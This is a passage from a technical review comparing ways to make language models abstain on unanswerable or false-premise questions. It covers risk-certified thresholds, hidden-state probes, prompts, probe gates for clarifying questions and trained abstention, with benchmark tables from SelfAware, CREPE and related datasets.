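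Wagner calculates a second bound for wrong answers in the same way. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. He calls a policy certified if both bounds are within their limits. The table shows coverage for certified policies and a dash for policies that failed. The fused score combines answerability and confidence into one number with a single threshold.

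| Policy | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-confidence alone | 0.12 | – | 0.27 | 0.31 | – |
| Answerability alone | – | – | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Two thresholds | – | – | – | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Fused score | 0.88 | – | – | 0.81 | – |

On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, two thresholds more than doubled the coverage of answer-confidence alone, but the fused score had slightly higher coverage than both. Wagner certified the fused score against both risk limits, even though he argues that only the two-threshold policy can report the risks separately. A single threshold can't control each risk separately, because tightening it to prevent one kind of mistake also changes the risk of the other. Wagner's results for the 14-billion-parameter model include a certificate for answerability alone, at a coverage of 0.35, although he describes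 the two-threshold policy as the only one certified on that model.

The samples are too small to rank the policies reliably. Coverage for Llama is measured on 16 questions. The two-threshold policy answered 12 of them, the fused score 13 and answer-confidence 5. An exact 95% interval for 12 out of 16 is about 0.48 to 0.93.

The limit on wrong answers is also loose, because a system could meet it while nearly half of its answers to answerable questions were wrong. Llama answered 42% of the answerable questions correctly. Out of 100 such questions, a coverage of 0.75 would give about 32 right answers, and answering half of the other 58 would add 29 wrong ones. In the check, the two-threshold policy answered only 3 of the 18 questions that Llama got wrong. At that rate, just under a quarter of its answers would be wrong.

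Wagner also tried limits of 0.30 and 0.20 on wrong answers, but the two-threshold policy met neither on any model. With 18 questions, even a policy that answered none of them would have an upper bound of 0.15, so a limit below that would need more labelled questions, however good the scores were.

To test how much these results depend on the division of the questions, Wagner repeated the procedure with 100 random divisions for each model except the 14-billion-parameter one. For Llama, the two-threshold policy was certified in 68 of the 100 runs, and its coverage averaged 0.59, well below the 0.75 from the original division. For the three smaller models, it was certified in only 18 to 32 runs. On the test questions, certified policies never exceeded the limit on unanswerable questions, and at most 1 in 18 exceeded the limit on wrong answers.

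These repetitions test the procedure, but they reuse the same few hundred questions, so they don't show how it performs on other kinds of question. A certificate applies only to questions like those used in the check. SelfAware is also an easy case for the answerability score, because wording alone nearly separates its answerable questions from its unanswerable ones.

CREPE is a harder test, and certified policies answered far fewer of its questions. Wagner used a single threshold on the probe's score, with a 15% limit on answering questions that rest on a false premise. Four of the five models met the limit, but they answered only 9% to 25% of the sound test questions. With Llama, the system answered none of the 77 false-premise questions in the check, which gives an upper bound of 3.8% on the rate of answering such questions. It then answered 7 of 91 (7.7%) in the test, which is within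 the 15% limit but twice the bound from the check.

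## The approaches compared on the same questions

The scores behind Wagner's certificates come from a July 2026 experiment that ran several detectors on the same questions, so a difference in the questions cannot explain why one detector does better than another. Wagner gave five models balanced samples of SelfAware questions. For each question, he recorded the model's confidence in its answer and its hidden state at the end of the prompt, and asked the model directly whether it could answer.

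### Answer-confidence and unanswerable questions

Wagner trained two logistic regressions to predict the answerability label, one on the answer-confidence and the uncertainty of the first token, both taken from the model's output, and the other on the hidden state. P(IK) and P(True) came from prompts and needed no labels. The table gives AUROC for separating answerable from unanswerable questions.

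| Detector | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-confidence, trained | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| P(IK) | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Perfect knowledge of correctness | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The last row is a calculation, not a measurement. It describes an imaginary detector that always knows whether the model will answer correctly. This detector gives a high score to the questions the model gets right and the same low score to all the others. If the model answers a share *c* of the answerable questions correctly, then

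$$\text{AUROC}=c+\frac{1-c}{2}=\frac{1+c}{2},$$

because an answerable question outscores an unanswerable one if the model gets it right and ties with it otherwise. Llama answered 42% correctly, which gives 0.71.

On this dataset, even knowing exactly which answers were correct would therefore be a mediocre way to detect unanswerable questions. Answer-confidence measures correctness imperfectly, so it does slightly worse. The same two output numbers predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84 in the four smaller models and 0.64 in the largest.

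Wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions probably get similar confidence scores because the model has no dominant answer in either case. For a well-known fact, it might give the right name a probability of 0.95, which has a logarithm of −0.05. For an obscure fact, it might spread its probability evenly over five plausible names, giving each a probability of 0.2 and a logarithm of −1.6. The question of whether humans are alone in the universe also has several plausible answers, so the model's confidence can fall in the same low range. This explanation fits Wagner's measurements, but he did not test it.

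On a standardized scale, average confidence was 0.82 to 1.03 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but it differed by at most 0.32 between wrong answers and unanswerable questions. In three models, confidence was higher on the unanswerable questions than on the wrong answers, although the difference was clear only in Qwen2.5-3B. By contrast, the hidden-state probe's average scores differed by 1.67 to 1.83 between wrong answers and unanswerable questions, but by at most 0.12 between right and wrong answers.

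Wagner retrained the probe without the questions that the model had answered wrongly, to test whether this pattern arose because the labels put right and wrong answers in the same class. The retrained probe still ranked those questions above the unanswerable ones, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, so the labels are not the cause. The wording of the questions could be, since SelfAware's answerable questions come from the same sources whether or not a model gets them right, and a classifier given only the words reaches 0.87.

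For Gemma and Llama, P(IK) beat the last row of the table by a wide margin. These models often output "yes" for answerable questions that they then got wrong, so a "yes" can't simply be an accurate prediction that they will be right. Their outputs seem to have depended partly on the kind of question. That helps to detect unanswerable questions, but it makes P(IK) a worse guide to whether the model will be right.

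The comparison also favors the hidden states because their regression had thousands of inputs, while the regression on the output had two, although Wagner describes them as having equal capacity. A detector that used more of the output, for example by measuring agreement among several sampled answers, might do better than 0.67, but he did not test one.

### False premises in questions from one source

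CREPE is a fairer test because its sound questions and false-premise questions come from the same forum. Wagner used 500 of each and tested the detectors on half of them. He also added a premise check, which prompts the model to judge whether the question rests on a false premise. The table again gives AUROC.

| Detector | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
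| Answer-confidence, trained | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| P(IK) | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Premise check | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Words of the question only | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Probe trained on CREPE | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
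| Difference in means from CREPE | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Answer-confidence detects false premises at close to chance, so the models were about as confident when the premise was false as when it was sound. P(IK) estimates whether the model can answer correctly, so a false premise that the model hasn't detected shouldn't lower it. P(True) is only a little better than answer-confidence. The premise check tests for false premises directly, but it beats P(IK) in only three models and ties with it in Gemma. In Qwen2.5-3B it does worse than chance, because that model labelled nearly every question sound.

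The detectors that used CREPE labels and hidden states did best in every model. But the probe trained on SelfAware, which had no CREPE labels, was within 0.03 of the premise check in the four models where the check worked. Much of the advantage over asking the model therefore seems to come from having labelled questions of the right kind. Wagner did not include labelled examples in the prompts, and doing so might have narrowed the gap.

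In Wagner's experiments, the difference in means beat logistic regression in all five models, whereas Lavi and colleagues found that logistic regression did slightly better within a single dataset. Wagner had about 500 training questions and a weaker signal, and an average is harder to overfit than thousands of separately fitted weights. But with about 250 test questions of each kind, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so the smallest of these differences could be due to chance.

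### Letting a probe decide when to challenge

An operator might prefer the model to correct a false premise rather than abstain, since a correction would be more useful. Wagner tested two prompts on 120 sound and 120 false-premise CREPE questions that he had not used to train the probe. In the ordinary prompt, he asked only for an answer. In the challenge prompt, he added an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering.

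In the version with a probe, the model received the challenge prompt only if the probe's score suggested a false premise, which happened for 35% of the questions. As a control, Wagner gave the model the challenge prompt for a random 35% of the questions. The table shows how often the reply contested the premise.

| Use of the challenge prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, false premises | Llama-3.1-8B, sound questions | Qwen2.5-7B, false premises | Qwen2.5-7B, sound questions |
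|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| When the probe suggests it | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The instruction alone made both models dispute premises almost indiscriminately. One reply denied that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is an antibiotic. This is expected given the premise-check scores, because a model that can barely tell false premises from sound ones can't follow the instruction selectively.

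The probe made the challenges somewhat more selective. In Llama, the share of challenged premises that were false rose from 56% with the instruction alone to 75% with the probe. Wagner describes this as roughly tripling precision, but three is the ratio of justified to unjustified challenges, up from 1.3. The probe also eliminated many justified challenges, and 58% of the false premises went unchallenged.

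Half of these questions had false premises, compared with a quarter in CREPE's test data. At that lower share, if the rates stayed the same, 30% of the model's challenges would be justified when it always receives the instruction, and 50% with the probe.

A model can also be right to challenge a question but give the wrong correction. Wagner compared the replies to the challenge prompt with CREPE's reference corrections, using a program that judges whether one text implies another. Only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises passed this check. Some of the others were probably good corrections in different words, so the true share may be higher. The zeros in the first row may also be too low, because Wagner counted only explicit denials and would have missed a gentler correction.

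### A hint against a direction on passages

Lavi and colleagues compared their direction with an ordinary prompt and with a prompt that included a hint about abstaining. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions each method caught when the direction came from the same dataset as the questions.

| Model and method | SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
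| Llama-3-8B, ordinary prompt | 30.1 | 15.4 | 47.9 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompt with the hint | 57.3 | 41.9 | 63.7 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, direction | 80.3 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 77.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B, ordinary prompt | 24.4 | 8.4 | 57.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B, prompt with the hint | 64.9 | 33.1 | 79.0 | 82.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, direction | 81.6 | 90.7 | 83.4 | 71.9 |

The direction was calculated from hidden states the model produced while reading the prompt with the hint, so the last two rows for each model describe the same inputs. On RepLiQA, the direction flagged 96.1% of the unanswerable questions, but Llama abstained on 41.9%. Llama therefore answered at least 54% of the unanswerable questions even though the direction flagged them.

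On MuSiQue, the hint caught more unanswerable questions than the direction in both models. These percentages don't count needless refusals, so they don't show that the hint was the better detector on this dataset. Lavi and colleagues report that the direction outperformed the prompts overall when they also counted mistakes on answerable questions.

The direction no longer does best when its threshold doesn't suit the dataset. With Llama, a direction and threshold taken from MuSiQue caught fewer unanswerable questions than the ordinary prompt on both SQuAD 2.0 and Natural Questions, although they also flagged hardly any answerable ones. The hint could work better for someone without labels from the right dataset.

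The older models that Slobodkin and colleagues tested responded much better to a hint. On SQuAD 2.0, prompting with the hint gave an F1 1.6 to 2.6 points higher than a probe on the ordinary prompt. On Natural Questions, the probe was ahead by 0.2 to 3.4 points. Its lead was large only on MuSiQue, at 11.0 and 21.4 points in two models and 2.8 points in a third. How much a probe improves on a good prompt therefore depends on the model as well as the questions.

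### A probe gate against a one-line prompt

Lavi and colleagues used labelled questions from the dataset they tested on to find their direction. In October 2026, Kamiński and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the probe has to work on a kind of question it was not trained on. They used the probe as a gate that replaces the model's answer with a fixed abstention when the calibrated probability exceeds 0.5. They compared this with adding one line to the prompt that invited the model to abstain.

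The test had 2,368 questions, half of them unanswerable, and covered math problems, passages and questions that nobody can answer. The table shows the share of questions on which the system either abstained correctly or gave the right answer.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| Probe gate | 0.589 | 0.525 | 0.609 | 0.515 |
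| Prompt inviting abstention | 0.636 | 0.611 | 0.663 | 0.582 |

The gate scored higher than ordinary generation in all four models but 0.05 to 0.09 lower than the prompt. The score is easy to raise by refusing. A system that abstained on every question would get 0.50, and the gate scored barely higher than that for Granite and Ministral. For Qwen, it blocked 86% of the unanswerable questions but also 64% of the answerable ones.

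The main problem was the threshold. For the two models that Kamiński and colleagues examined in detail, Qwen and Granite, the gate blocked 94% to 99% of the math problems and none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. Yet within each dataset, the probe was usually still better than chance at ranking unanswerable questions above answerable ones.

None of the nine thresholds tried on the same questions beat the prompt. Their best scores were 0.603 for Qwen and 0.549 for Granite. Separate thresholds for math problems and passages might do better, but setting them would require labels, which this test was designed to avoid.

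### Asking for missing information in a conversation

In a conversation, the system can ask for the missing information instead of abstaining. Kamiński and colleagues tested this on the 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece. They trained the probes on other conversations from the same collection, because probes trained on single questions had failed. When the gate detected missing information, an added instruction made the model ask one clarifying question.

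To simulate a user's reply, a language model chose which piece of unrevealed information answered the question. The reply repeated that piece word for word, so it could not reveal anything else. A person checked 60 of these exchanges and judged 56 correct.

The researchers compared the probe gate with two prompting methods. In one, they prompted the model to ask when unsure. In the other, called a recap, a final message repeated everything the user had said before the model's last answer. They also tested a gate that used the true labels and one that triggered questions at random moments, as often as the probe gate did. The table gives the share of conversations that ended in a correct result.

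| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 0.764 | 0.598 | 0.506 | 0.811 |
| Prompt to ask when unsure | 0.759 | 0.811 | 0.459 | 0.766 |
| Recap | 0.837 | 0.825 | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Probe gate | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.584 | 0.853 |
| Gate with true labels | 0.721 | 0.681 | 0.660 | 0.861 |
| Random gate | 0.510 | 0.537 | 0.300 | 0.584 |

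The probe gate did significantly better than ordinary generation for Granite and Gemma and significantly worse for Qwen. There was no clear difference for Ministral. The recap scored higher than the gate for every model, though the lead was clear only for Qwen and Granite, where it was 0.144.

Poor detection explains little of this. When the gate triggered a request for more information, some was still missing 74% to 88% of the time, compared with 55% to 58% for the random gate. Gating on the true labels would have raised the success rate by at most 0.08. For Qwen, even the gate with true labels did worse than ordinary generation.

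One reason is that early answers did little harm. Conversations with a premature answer ended correctly about as often as the others. In the conversation about Maria's muffins, for example, the user had given the number of trays, the muffins per tray and the price, but had not yet mentioned that a quarter of the muffins were for donation. The gate did not detect that information was missing, and the model answered $144. After the next message, the model corrected its answer to $108.

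The models also asked poor questions, which a better probe would not fix. In 62% to 77% of the conversations with the probe gate, the model asked at least one question that none of the user's remaining information could answer.

Premature answers could matter much more if a user acted on the first reply or never supplied the missing detail. In this dataset, the user always reveals everything eventually, which favors methods that wait for the last message.

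### A trained model in the same comparison

None of these comparisons includes a model trained to abstain. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared one with a probe and a prompt, using Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The model trained with their reward for stopping after detecting a gap abstained on 83.4% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 79.2% for the probe and 79.4% for the prompt alone. The difference was larger on the answerable questions, where the trained model abstained needlessly on 18.4% and the probe on 33.3%.

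In this experiment, training reduced needless refusals without missing more unanswerable questions. But the training questions came from the same two benchmarks as the test questions, so the result doesn't show how the trained model would do on unfamiliar kinds of questions. The experiment also covered only one model, which had 4 billion parameters.

Other studies compare training with prompting but leave out probes. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Granite model, trained to classify whether a set of documents is enough to answer a question. On a conversational test, the adapter detected more unanswerable questions than the unmodified model and had a higher overall F1. Replies to answerable questions became slightly less faithful to the documents, but a combined score for correct abstentions and faithful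 answers rose by 7%.

Amayuelas and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models to distinguish questions with known answers from those without, and report that the models then performed as well as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on this task. Their result shows that training can make up for a model's smaller size, but not whether a probe on the same Llama models would have done as well.

Kapoor and colleagues compared prompts, a classifier on frozen hidden states and fine-tuning on the same questions, and fine-tuning did best. But their labels marked whether answers were correct, rather than whether questions were answerable. On Wagner's questions, even a perfect predictor of correctness would score only 0.64 to 0.71 for answerability, so the ranking may not hold for unanswerable questions.

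### Combining results from different studies

Scores from separate papers are a poor substitute for testing the approaches on the same questions, because the models and tasks also differ. In Llama, the SQuAD 2.0 direction of Lavi and colleagues caught a larger share of the unanswerable questions than the model that Liang and colleagues trained, and flagged a smaller share of the answerable ones. But the direction came from an 8-billion-parameter model that only had to check short passages, while the trained model had 3 billion parameters and faced a mixture of math and other tasks. Either the model size or the tasks could explain the direction's better scores.

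Comparing each method with a prompt in its own study removes some of these differences, but the results still conflict. Training beat a prompt with examples in Liang and colleagues' study and a prompt without examples in Tsvilodub and colleagues' study. The results for probing are mixed, so they don't show whether training is better. A prompt beat Kamiński and colleagues' probe gate, but Lavi and colleagues' direction beat a prompt. These two studies measured probes under very different conditions, since Lavi and colleagues used 2,000 labelled questions from the dataset under test and the probe gate had none.

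A direct test would use the same labelled questions for all three approaches, as training data for the probe and the model and as worked examples in the prompt. It would then compare how many unanswerable questions each approach detects when all three wrongly refuse the same share of answerable ones, both on the kinds of question in the labelled set and on new kinds.
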